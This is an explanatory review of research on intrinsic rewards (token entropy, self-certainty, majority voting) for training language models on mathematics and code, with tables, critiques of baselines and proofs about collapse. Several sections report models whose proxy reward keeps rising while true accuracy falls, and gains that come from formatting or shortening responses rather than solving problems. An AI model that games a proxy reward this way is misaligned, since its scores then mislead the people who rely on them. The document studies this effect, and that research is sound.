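The gain from the random reward shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from the format reward disappears. RLSC ends less than two points above the random reward. TTRL still has the largest gain, but it trained on the test questions.

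These corrections may go too far. Each score after training comes from the original group's own set-up, and a better set-up might have raised it too. If a better set-up had added 15 points both before and after training, the original gains would have been right. Checking this requires testing both models under the same conditions, which Chandak and colleagues couldn't do without the trained models. Some of their comparisons also use an official score for the untrained model that was obtained with worked examples in the prompt, while the trained model was tested without any. They concede that this isn't entirely fair, but argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt.

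According to a summary in Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, the critique found that the RENT paper's untrained model beat the trained one on GSM8K when the untrained model was asked to put its answers in a box. According to the same summary, Intuitor's trained model scored no higher than the official result for its starting model when given worked examples.

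The *Spurious Rewards* team replied that its findings hold across several prompts. The starting score, however, depends heavily on the prompt. The team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that leaving out Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text that marks a user's message and the model's turn, also raised the untrained scores considerably. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back up to that level.

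Chance also adds error. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 random seeds each, and pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds. The variation was worst on AIME 2024, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. When they evaluated published models under one set-up, Qwen2.5-Math base models still showed gains from reinforcement learning with verified rewards, though the trained models often scored below the instruction-tuned versions. The comparison did not include the intrinsic rewards of mid-2025, which came later.

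### Twenty steps of formatting

Corrected baselines suggest that formatting accounts for part of the early gain. To measure how much, Zhang and colleagues in *No Free Lunch* sorted Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 responses by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format, before and during training with the self-certainty reward.

| Training step | Right, in the required format | Right, in another format | All right answers |
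|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The benchmark gives credit only for the first column, which rose by 28 in 20 steps. Over the same steps, the total number of right answers fell by two, so all of the measured gain came from putting answers in the box. By step 40 the model really was solving fewer problems. The paper lists 235 right answers for that step, but it has swapped the totals for right and wrong answers. Intuitor's main experiment used the same model, reward and training problems. Its whole MATH500 gain came in the first ten steps, so much of that gain probably came from formatting too.

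Shorter responses helped for a related reason. The limit on MATH500 was 3,072 tokens, and some untrained models ran out of space after they had solved the problem. When asked for the remainder of a polynomial division, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct answer, −13*x* + 3, but used the rest of its tokens on whether to write it as 3 − 13*x*. After 40 training steps with a token-entropy reward, it solved the problem briefly and boxed the answer. After 80 steps, its response was also brief, but it made an arithmetic error. It listed the right terms, added 5*x* + 7*x* − 12*x* − 8*x* − 5*x* to get −5*x*, and didn't check the sum.

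Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. As evidence, they counted occurrences of 14 words that signal doubt or a change of direction, such as "but", "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". With the self-certainty reward, the frequency of these words in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 0.054 to 0.044 in the first 20 steps and to 0.034 by step 80.

The word counts fit the explanation only loosely. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 57.1% at step 20 to 52.2% at step 80, but the frequency of words expressing doubt was 0.044 at both steps. The decline in these words also began while most scores were still rising, so a lower count doesn't show whether a model has stopped rambling or stopped checking its work.

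The token limit may better explain the gains. With the token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 79.8% on MATH500 in 60 steps. On AIME 2025, where responses could be up to 20,480 tokens long, the same run fell from 50.0% to 38.5%. AIME problems are harder and there are few of them, but we would expect this pattern if much of the MATH500 gain came from fitting the answer into a tight limit.

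### Instruction-tuned and merged models

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, already teaches it to follow a format. If formatting accounts for most of the early gain, instruction-tuned models should improve little. With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on MATH500 fell from 63.6% to 62.1% after 20 steps and to 49.6% after 80.

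Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to entropy. Their rewards all lower it, and an instruction-tuned model has less of it to lose. To get models in between, they averaged the parameters of the base and instruction-tuned versions:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

Then they trained each mixture with the self-certainty reward.

| Instruct share *r* | Starting entropy | Result of training |
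|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | clear gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | little or none |
| 1 | 0.377 | little or none |

Starting entropy predicts the outcome here, but it may not be the cause. Merging in a larger share of the instruct model changes the entropy but also makes the model better at following the format, which would leave less to gain whatever the entropy was. The rule also isn't general, since RENT improved instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with an entropy reward.

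Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is the main exception to the early peak. Trained with self-certainty as the reward, it rose from 53.2% to 67.0% on MATH500 after 80 steps and was still improving. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its stronger knowledge of mathematics. But it belongs to the model family already noted for contaminated benchmarks and sensitivity to prompts, and its score on grade-school problems rose from 26.5% to 74.2% in 20 steps, which again looks like a gain from better formatting.

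### What a sound control needs

The most direct control is a second run with random rewards and the same model, data, algorithm and number of steps. The lay summary of the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this, along with tests on several model families. The algorithm has to match because the bias depends on it. The random-reward run also needs to be repeated, since its results can drift up or down by chance. For a base model, a run that rewards only the answer format is just as important, because random rewards don't specifically reward boxed answers and may teach the format more slowly.

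Researchers should give the untrained model the best prompt, temperature and token limit they can find, and tune the trained model's settings just as carefully. They should separately record correct answers that appear outside the answer box, as Zhang and colleagues did. For small benchmarks such as AIME, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. Some of the problems should be newer than the model, but similar enough to the old ones that a different kind of task can't explain a failure.

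Chandak and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the trained models and the individual responses behind each score. Anyone could then regrade the responses under a different rule to check whether a model had learned to solve a problem or only to put its answer in the required box.

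## The rewards trained side by side on mathematics and code

The experiments described so far differ in their models, problems and training lengths, so their scores can't show which reward works best or lasts longest. For mathematics, He and colleagues compared five intrinsic rewards under common conditions, using the same model. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four certainty rewards with training on test suites.

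### Five rewards on one model

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 competition problems on which SRT had collapsed. The five rewards were the majority vote, self-certainty, average token entropy, average log-probability, and RLSC's product of token probabilities. Each training step used 64 problems with eight responses per problem, so one pass through the data took about 270 steps. They tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, with 32 responses per problem.

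The model trained with the majority reward at first matched or slightly outperformed a model trained with the answer key on all three benchmarks. The majority reward then kept rising while test accuracy fell. Poor settings could have caused this, so He and colleagues varied four settings for each reward. The table gives the results for the majority vote.

| Setting | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
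| Sampling temperature | 0.6 to 1.2 | best at 1.0; 1.2 stayed stable for longer but peaked lower |
| Problems per update | 1 to 64 | collapse within 20 steps at 1; most stable at 64 |
| KL penalty | 0 or 0.005 | collapse about 40 steps later with the penalty |
| Responses per problem | 4 to 32 | collapse within 180 steps at 32 and 220 at 16; none within one pass at 8 or fewer |

Nearly every setting ended in decline. When He and colleagues combined the most stable values and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that the starting model, rather than engineering choices, determines when collapse comes. But on this one starting model, collapse came anywhere from step 20 to step 1,000, depending on the settings. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that tuning postponed collapse without preventing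 it.

Part of that range comes from counting steps rather than updates. The algorithm updates the parameters once per step when each update uses 64 problems, but 64 times when each uses one, all before the model answers any new problems. Twenty steps of the second kind contain 1,280 updates, more than the longest run took to collapse. He et al. attribute the early collapse to outdated votes, because the later updates in a step rely on answers from an earlier version of the policy. The number of updates could explain it equally well.

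Self-certainty follows the pattern of rise and fall less closely than the other rewards. Changing the number of responses or the number of problems per update hardly affected it, and in several of these runs it neither collapsed nor improved accuracy much. It did collapse when other models were trained for longer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, this happened after about 200 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was still improving at step 80 when Zhang and colleagues trained it for *No Free Lunch*. The majority reward remained stable on that model on mathematics problems. Every other model tested failed under prolonged training.

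### Three failure patterns

With their separately tuned settings, the five rewards failed in three different ways.

| Reward | Pattern | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | gradual decline | no collapse within one pass |
| Self-certainty | gradual decline | no collapse within one pass |
| Product of probabilities | length collapse | too short to solve the problem |
| Average token entropy | repetition | padded with predictable text |
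| Average log-probability | repetition | padded with predictable text |

He and colleagues also tracked how often the favoured answer (the majority answer or the one in the highest-scoring response) was right. This accuracy held up best with the majority vote and self-certainty. They suggest that the majority vote lasts longer because it scores whole answers rather than individual tokens.

They suggest that averaging the log-probabilities, instead of taking the product of probabilities, would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. However, average log-probability was one of the five rewards, and it failed because the model produced repetitive text.

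### Training on a single problem

A benchmark average can't show whether training corrects wrong answers or only makes the model surer of the answers it already gives. He et al. therefore trained the model separately on each of 25 problems drawn at random from MATH500, with average log-probability as the reward. Each run made 100 passes over its problem. Throughout, they checked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable token.

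In 22 of the 25 runs, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model grew more confident in it. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong. He et al. call this *sharpening*, because training moves probability towards outputs that were already likely. With only 25 problems, the true share of runs that change the outcome could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

Training largely followed the sampled response with the highest reward, the one in which the model was most confident, rather than the greedy answer. In the two runs that ended well, this response was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong. In the run that ended badly, it alternated between correct and incorrect.

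Training on one problem can also change the answer to another. He and colleagues took six problems on which the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong, trained on each separately, and tested the model on two other problems. The model's confidence in its wrong answers to the training problems increased, but its greedy answers to both test problems changed from wrong to right.

This is weaker evidence of general improvement than it seems. The two test problems were the same two that the model had learned to solve when it trained on them directly. It already tended to be most confident when it solved them correctly, so any training that made it more confident could have changed its answers from wrong to right. A fairer test would include problems that the model solves at the start, such as the one it later got wrong.

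### How the size of the training set matters

He and colleagues then trained with the majority reward on random subsets of DAPO-17k, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable. With 512 or more, the majority reward rose while the answers got worse. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, training always collapsed with 512 problems and never with 32.

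Repeated exposure to the same problems can't be the cause. Over 600 steps, the model saw each problem 600 times when trained on the smallest set but only about once when trained on the largest. He et al. think training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

They also compared four complete datasets, training for one pass on each. The reward and the true accuracy diverged on the two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, but not on those with 8,000 and 17,000. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of dataset size, because a pass through 56,000 problems takes about 875 steps and a pass through 8,000 takes only 125. The longer training alone could account for the difference.

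Because training on small sets is stable, majority voting is better suited to training on the test problems, as TTRL does. When the model trained on the 40 AMC problems, the majority reward and the true accuracy both rose and then levelled off. Accuracy also improved on AIME 2024, which the model had not trained on.

He and colleagues also confirmed that a single response from a model trained with TTRL can be more accurate than the model's majority vote before training. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority accuracy levelled off at 50.8% with 1,024 responses per problem. After training, a single response was right 68.1% of the time. (The paper gives the benchmark as AIME 2024, but Zuo and colleagues reported 68.1% for AMC.) Some of the 17-point difference may again come from better formatting.

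Training on small sets remained stable even when the majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues chose 32 problems from DAPO-17k on which a wrong answer had won more than 40% of 64 votes. Early in training, one or two of the 32 majority answers were occasionally right, and after step 100 none were. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose.

Some of this gain may come from the model learning to finish within the token limit and box its answer, as in Shao and colleagues' runs with wrong labels. That share could be measured with a run that rewards only the format.

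### Collapse as a test of the starting model

Some models can be trained on the majority reward much longer than others before they collapse, and He and colleagues turned this time to collapse into a measurement. The measurement relies on *reward accuracy*, the share of responses for which the majority reward equals the reward that an answer key would give. Suppose the right answer is 15 and eight responses give 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 7 and 20. The majority answer is 12, so the three responses of 12 wrongly earn 1 and the two responses of 15 wrongly earn 0. The other three correctly earn 0, so the reward accuracy is 3/8. If all eight responses gave 12, the reward accuracy would be zero.

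*Model Collapse Step* is the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. A model whose wrong answers are scattered stays above 1% through lucky guesses. Accuracy falls below 1% only when the model agrees with itself almost completely and is wrong almost every time.

He et al. measured the collapse step for seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and compared it with each model's improvement on AIME 2024 after one pass of training on DAPO-17k with the answer key. Models that collapsed later improved more. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did. It also has an advantage on multiple-choice questions, where pass@k approaches 1 for any model that guesses often enough.

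With settings chosen to cause rapid collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. A difference in gains between the three that collapsed within 22 steps and the four that lasted more than 100 would be enough to produce a strong correlation. With so few models and a benchmark of 30 problems, the result provides little evidence about whether the measure can rank models within either group.

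He and colleagues estimate that the measurement needs 1.19 billion tokens, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion needed to train all seven models with the answer key. Their calculation assumes 32 problems per step. With their usual 64, the saving would be about 2.8-fold. Computing reward accuracy requires an answer key, although they say the measurement does not. Without a key, one could watch for the majority reward to approach 1, but this would also happen if a model had simply learned to solve the problems.

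### Four certainty rewards on code

Jin and colleagues left out agreement rewards because programs are hard to compare. They tested self-certainty, average token entropy, average log-probability, and the gap between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the whole response. As a control, they used GRPO with a verified reward from test suites. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already been fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning examples. They trained it on 6,753 competitive programming problems, with 16 responses to each and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

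The table gives accuracy in per cent on version 5 of LiveCodeBench, whose problems date from August 2024 to February 2025. Training with test suites reached 15.4% at step 100.

| Certainty reward | Peak | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6 (step 30) | 13.9 (step 160) |
| Self-certainty | 15.2 (step 50) | 9.3 (step 200) |
| Log-probability | 15.1 (step 50) | 13.9 (step 170) |
| Top-two gap | 15.0 (step 40) | 13.3 (step 150) |

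At their peaks, all four rewards came close to training with test suites or slightly exceeded it. Token entropy's lead of 1.2 points is about three of the benchmark's 279 problems. By step 80, training with test suites was ahead, and someone without test suites wouldn't know when to stop training. When Jin and colleagues allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens, the model trained with test suites solved 17.9% of the problems in one attempt and 30.8% in eight. The best figures from either entropy-based reward (token entropy or log-probability) were 14.7% in one attempt and 26.9% in eight.

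Over the same period, average response length with each of the four certainty rewards fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. When test suites supplied the reward, it was still about 5,300 at step 100. Under the certainty rewards, words typical of reasoning became less than half as common, and repetition increased.

Jin and colleagues say responses shrink because shorter ones score higher. But all four rewards are averages over the response, so being short doesn't in itself raise the score. A more likely explanation is that exploratory reasoning is harder to predict than code, so a model that drops the reasoning and writes only the program raises its average confidence.

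In the longer runs that produced the final scores above, responses under every reward except self-certainty grew to about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit. With eight or 12 responses per problem instead of 16, they shrank to about 1,400 tokens or fewer. Either the responses in the longer runs shrank first and then grew, or runs with the same settings can fail in different ways. Repetitive text and a bare program are both easy to predict, so an averaged reward can be high for either.

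Changes in settings did not remove the problem. A KL penalty slowed the loss of entropy but did not stop it. A sampling temperature of 1.2 led to lower final scores than 0.8 with all four rewards. In mathematics, by contrast, He and colleagues had found that the higher temperature delayed collapse with three of their four certainty rewards. The rewards differed most when each batch of responses was reused three times, which raised accuracy to 17.7% with test suites and adjusted clipping but lowered it to 8.3% with token entropy as the reward.

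Training directly on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems helped only for a while. Responses began to collapse around step 70, and accuracy under self-certainty fell from 16% to 10%. This doesn't contradict the finding in mathematics, where training on 128 problems was safe and training on 512 was not, but it suggests being careful about assuming that any set of test problems is small enough to be safe.

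### Confidence in right and wrong programs

To find out why the rewards stopped helping, Jin and colleagues compared the confidence scores of correct and incorrect programs after 105 training steps. They measured the separation with the *rank-biserial correlation*, which is the chance that a random correct program scores higher than a random incorrect one, minus the chance that it scores lower. The correlation is 1 if every correct program scores higher than every incorrect one, and 0 if the two chances are equal.

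All four confidence measures separated correct programs from incorrect ones better in the model trained with test suites than in the model trained with self-certainty. Self-certainty training had raised the confidence scores of both correct and incorrect programs, so the two groups overlapped more. The other three certainty rewards had the same effect.

These comparisons combine programs written for different problems, so part of the separation may come from the model being more confident on easy problems. They can't measure how well the scores separate right from wrong programs for the *same* problem, which GRPO depends on.

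### Certainty rewards as a warm-up

A reward that eventually fails might still be useful if it prepared a model for training with test suites. Jin and colleagues took models from different stages of certainty training and trained each for 40 more steps with the verified reward. The table gives the best LiveCodeBench accuracy, in per cent, that they report for each run.

| Warm-up reward | After 50 warm-up steps | After 105 warm-up steps |
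|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| Token entropy | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Log-probability | 14.3 | 13.9 |
| Top-two gap | 14.6 | 14.2 |

None of these runs beat the 15.4% that the model reached with test suites alone. Jin and colleagues attribute the poor results of late warm-ups to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which leaves GRPO little to compare. The damage was clearest after a self-certainty warm-up. After a token-entropy warm-up, the model recovered almost completely, even though its entropy had also collapsed.

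The warm-up might still save test runs. A model trained for 50 steps with self-certainty as the reward and 40 with test suites came within 0.3 points of one trained for 100 steps with test suites. Showing that the first 50 steps contributed anything would require a comparison with a model trained for 40 steps with test suites alone, which may score about as well.

### The dispute over starting entropy

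In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues found that intrinsic rewards improved models with high starting entropy but not models with low starting entropy. However, He and colleagues dispute that entropy is a good guide to which models will benefit. They compared base models with models that had been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Both base models started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned models and collapsed sooner under the majority reward. Reward accuracy fell to almost zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B, but stayed above 0.8 for the fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The fine-tuned Llama model improved before it too collapsed.

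Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved, while He and colleagues measured how long training lasted. A base model can gain more accuracy but train for less time, because it has more to learn about the answer format and its initial behavior is less stable.

The results in *No Free Lunch* fit this reading. With the token-entropy reward, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 52.4% to 54.0% on MATH500 in 20 steps and had collapsed by step 40. The instruction-tuned version, which started with lower entropy, never improved, but it did not collapse until after step 40. With average log-probability as the reward, the base model collapsed within 20 steps, while the instruction-tuned one lasted beyond step 60. The results of Zhang and colleagues therefore agree with those of their critics on the timing of collapse.

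Fine-tuning changes far more than entropy, so neither comparison isolates the effect of entropy. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) isolated it better by varying the sampling temperature, which changes how certain a network is without changing its parameters. Ding trained a tiny Transformer to judge which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. The higher the temperature, the more often the network collapsed under a majority reward. Collapse also became more common with more training problems, as in the experiments on DAPO-17k. This supports He and colleagues, but a network that chooses between two answers is much simpler than a language model, and Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

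A model's stability also depends on the reward and the task. He and colleagues compared four models under majority voting and found DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B the most stable, but it lost most of its reasoning within 100 steps when Jin and colleagues trained it on code with certainty rewards.

### Whether the results carry over to larger models

Most of these findings come from models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. He and colleagues compared two pairs of models of different sizes, and the larger model collapsed sooner in both. Qwen3-4B-Base failed well before Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama failed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. He and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the reward.

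Jin and colleagues repeated their comparison on two larger models and on the original with a longer token limit. In two of these three setups, they also tested a random reward. The table shows percentage accuracy on LiveCodeBench version 5.

| Model | Test suites | Best certainty reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.5 | 14.5 (top-two gap) | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6 | 41.5 (self-certainty) | – |
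| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1 | 17.1 (top-two gap) | 15.5 |

The random reward beat every certainty reward on the smallest model and did about as well as they did on the 7-billion-parameter model. These results suggest that the certainty rewards provided little or no information about which programs were correct.

Qwen3-4B is an exception. Training it with self-certainty as the reward beat training it with test suites by almost seven points, and the lead lasted to the end of training at step 105. On newer LiveCodeBench problems, the two scored almost the same, 26.3% and 26.5%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can use certainty rewards without severe collapse. Size alone can't be the reason, because the 7-billion-parameter model did much worse with these rewards.

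The 16,000-token limit may have affected the scores. Qwen3-4B solved more than 60% of AIME 2024 problems after training with either reward, so it was already a strong reasoner, and such models often write long solutions. If some of its solutions ran past the limit, a reward that moderately shortened them would have raised its score. The missing random-reward run would have helped test this.

None of the models in these two studies has more than 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues had found that training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with self-certainty as the reward matched training it with the answer key, but their main runs lasted only 58 steps, and many of the failures above appeared later than that. The effect of size is uncertain even among small models, since a 4-billion-parameter model did worse than a smaller one in mathematics, while a different version of it did unusually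 well on code.

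## What the rewards have in common

Entropy, self-certainty, response probability and majority votes have different formulas, and models trained on them fail in different ways. Yet nearly all of these rewards raise accuracy for a while and then lower it, which suggests a common mechanism. Researchers have looked for it by sorting the rewards into families and by proving what happens to a model that trains on them. The proofs explain fairly well why training makes a model more confident in its answers, but it has been harder to explain why a model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

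### Where the classifications differ

He et al. first classify rewards by their source. Intrinsic rewards come from the model and divide into the certainty and agreement families. External rewards come from outside the model but still don't require a human-written answer key. One external source is ordinary text, where the model reasons about what comes next and is rewarded for predicting it correctly. Another is any task whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a formula for an integral can be difficult to find, but a program can test a proposed one numerically at a few points.

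The boundary is not entirely clear. He et al. classify as external a method in which a model checks its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, because checking is easier than solving. But the same network produces both the solution and the check, so it can make the same mistake in both.

Yang and colleagues sort rewards by the evidence available when the reward is computed: the model's own statistics, a stored reference such as a known answer, or an observable result such as a program passing its tests. They also separate certainty rewards used alone from what they call entropy-assisted RLVR. In entropy-assisted RLVR, a verifier supplies the reward and entropy only helps decide which tokens to update or how strongly, so a method with "entropy" in its name may still need known answers.

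The two classifications differ on EMPO, which rewards a response by the share of other responses with the same meaning. Yang and colleagues discuss it under certainty, and He and colleagues list it under agreement. Both are reasonable, since that share also estimates the probability the model gives to that meaning. ETTRL, a variant of TTRL that uses entropy to guide its sampling, appears twice in Yang's survey, once under agreement and once among methods that keep a separate correctness signal, although ETTRL's signal is a majority vote.

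Yang and colleagues also point out that "intrinsic reward" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. That bonus encourages variety, whereas the intrinsic rewards described here reduce it.

### A general form

Jin and colleagues write the certainty rewards they tested in a single form. If *p*ₜ is the next-token distribution at position *t*, *y*ₜ the token drawn there, and *T* the length of the response, then

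$$r = f(\bar g), \qquad \bar g = \frac{g(p_1,y_1) + g(p_2,y_2) + \cdots + g(p_T,y_T)}{T}$$

The function *g* scores each position, and *f* transforms the average of these scores. In all four rewards, *f* leaves the average unchanged, so the rewards differ only in *g*. The function *g* can be minus the entropy of *p*ₜ, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to *p*ₜ, the log-probability of *y*ₜ, or the gap between the two most probable tokens.

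Of these, only the log-probability depends on which token the model drew at that position. The drawn token still affects later scores under every reward, because it becomes part of the text that the model continues. The last column of the table covers only the token's effect on the score at its own position.

| Reward | What it measures | Unit | Does the sampled token count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (EM-RL-token, RENT) | spread of the next-token distribution | token, summed or averaged | no |
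| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | distance from the uniform distribution | token, averaged | no |
| Top-two gap (RLSF) | lead of the most probable token | token, averaged over the answer or the response | no |
| Log-probability (EM-RL-sequence) | probability of the drawn tokens | token, summed or averaged | yes |
| Probability (RLSC) | probability of the exact text | response | yes |
| Majority vote (TTRL, SRT) | match with the most common answer | group of answers | through the final answer |
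| Meaning share (EMPO) | share of responses with the same meaning | group of answers | through the final answer |
| Consistency and volatility (CoVo) | how steadily the steps favour the response's own answer | group of answers | through the steps and the final answer |

He and colleagues fit most certainty and agreement rewards into one formula. It uses *cross-entropy*, which is low when a distribution π gives high probability to the outcomes that another distribution *q* favours:

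$$\mathbb{H}(q,\pi) = -\sum_v q(v)\log\pi(v) \qquad\quad r = \psi\Big(\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\mathbb{H}(q_i,\pi_i)\Big)$$

For a token-level reward, *I* is the set of positions in the response and π*ᵢ* is a next-token distribution. For an answer-level reward, *I* has one member and π*ᵢ* is the distribution over final answers. The sign σ is +1 or −1, and ψ is an increasing function.

Putting all of *q* on the sampled token, with σ = −1, gives the average log-probability. A uniform *q* with σ = +1 gives self-certainty, apart from a constant. Using the model's own distribution as *q*, with σ = −1, gives the negative token entropy. Putting all of *q* on the response's final answer and making ψ exponential gives EMPO's reward. He and colleagues obtain the majority reward as a limiting case by exaggerating the differences between answer probabilities until the most probable answer scores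 1 and every other answer scores 0.

Rewards that fit the formula can still rank responses in opposite orders. To produce RLSC's reward, ψ has to include the number of tokens, so a short guess can outscore a long response whose average log-probability is higher. The top-two gap doesn't fit the formula, because it isn't a cross-entropy.

### Three propositions about entropy

If the rewards share a mechanism, training on any of them should change the model in the same way. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues argue that the common effect is lower entropy. They prove three propositions about token entropy, self-certainty and average log-probability, and leave majority voting for later work.

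**Token entropy.** Zhang and colleagues define policy entropy as the average token entropy, so rewarding low average token entropy is equivalent to minimizing policy entropy. The entropy over complete responses may not fall, however, because a model can lower the average by writing longer text.

**Self-certainty.** Rewarding self-certainty reduces entropy if the policy is a *tabular softmax*. In such a policy, every token in every context has a parameter of its own, so an update in one context leaves all the others unchanged. The proof starts from an approximation for the effect of a small update Δθ on the entropy of a distribution *p*:

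$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim p}\big(\log p(v),\ \Delta\theta_v\big)$$

Entropy falls when the update favours tokens that were already probable, so that log-probability and the change in logit have a positive covariance. A gradient step on self-certainty changes each token's logit in proportion to *p*(*v*) − 1/*V*, where *V* is the vocabulary size. This is larger for more probable tokens, so the covariance can't be negative. With four tokens of probability 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.245 times the learning rate.

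However, this proof assumes that training adjusts the parameters to raise self-certainty directly, which GRPO doesn't do. If every response were a single token, all responses to a problem would have the same self-certainty. Every advantage would then be zero, so GRPO would change nothing, although the proof would still predict a fall in entropy.

Rewarding average log-probability reduces entropy if the policy is a tabular softmax and training uses the *natural policy gradient*, which here changes each parameter in proportion to the advantage. The proof treats a complete response as a single action. Entropy then falls if the reward has a positive covariance with the response's log-probability. Zhang and colleagues assert that the covariance is positive, but they don't prove it for responses of different lengths.

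The covariance can be negative. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to a one-token response and 0.1 to each of six 20-token responses. The average log-probability per token is −0.92 for the short response and −0.12 for each long one, so the reward is higher for the less probable responses. The update then raises the entropy over complete responses, although the average token entropy falls.

The measured entropy fell steadily with all three rewards, so the propositions describe the trend better than their assumptions would suggest. The resulting accuracy still differed widely. After 60 steps, Qwen3-4B scored 51.8% on MATH500 with self-certainty, 61.3% with average log-probability and 79.8% with token entropy.

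### How a majority reward sharpens the policy

You can't tell from falling entropy which answer is gaining probability. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Audrey Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by describing self-improvement as sharpening. Work by He and colleagues gives the details for the majority reward.

They consider one problem and one vote. Let π*ₖ* be the policy after *k* updates. The next policy should earn a high reward without moving too far from the current one, so it maximizes

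$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k\big)$$

where β sets the price of moving. This problem has a known exact solution:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_k(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response with the majority answer has a reward of 1, so its probability grows by a factor of e to the power 1/β before the division by *Z*. Every other response has a reward of 0 and is only divided by *Z*. If *p* is the total probability of the majority answer, *Z* cancels from its odds:

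$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, whether that answer is right or wrong. With β = 1, the factor is 2.72. A majority answer that starts with a share of 0.40, or odds of 0.67, can rise to a share of at most 0.64 after one update, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. These are upper limits because each gradient step in real training moves only part of the way to the exact solution.

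The growth compounds only because each update measures the KL divergence from the *current* policy. GRPO's usual penalty measures it from a fixed copy of the starting model. With a fixed copy and β = 1, the share would stop at 0.64 however long training lasted. In practice the penalty is absent or far too weak to impose such a limit. He and colleagues used no KL penalty in their default runs, and Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.005, which would allow a factor of e^200. The β in the derivation is therefore best understood as a stand-in for the size of an update, and the predicted speed of sharpening can't be calculated from the training settings.

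### The convergence theorem and its assumption

Repeating the update leads to a theorem. He and colleagues assume that the majority answer, *a*, never changes and that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution. The share of *a* then converges to 1, and the policy converges to

$$\pi_\infty(y\mid x) = \begin{cases}\pi_0(y\mid x)\,/\,P_0(a\mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ ends in } a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

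where *P*₀ is the starting probability of the answer. Convergence is *geometric*, meaning that the share left for other answers eventually shrinks by at least a fixed factor with each update. If every update reached the exact solution, that factor would approach e to the power −1/β.

He and colleagues tested the assumption on four MATH-500 problems, training on each separately for 50 steps with 1,024 responses per step. On each problem, the majority answer's share started between 7% and 15%, rose in each of the first ten steps, and ended between 98.5% and 99.8%. The majority answer stayed the same on all four problems.

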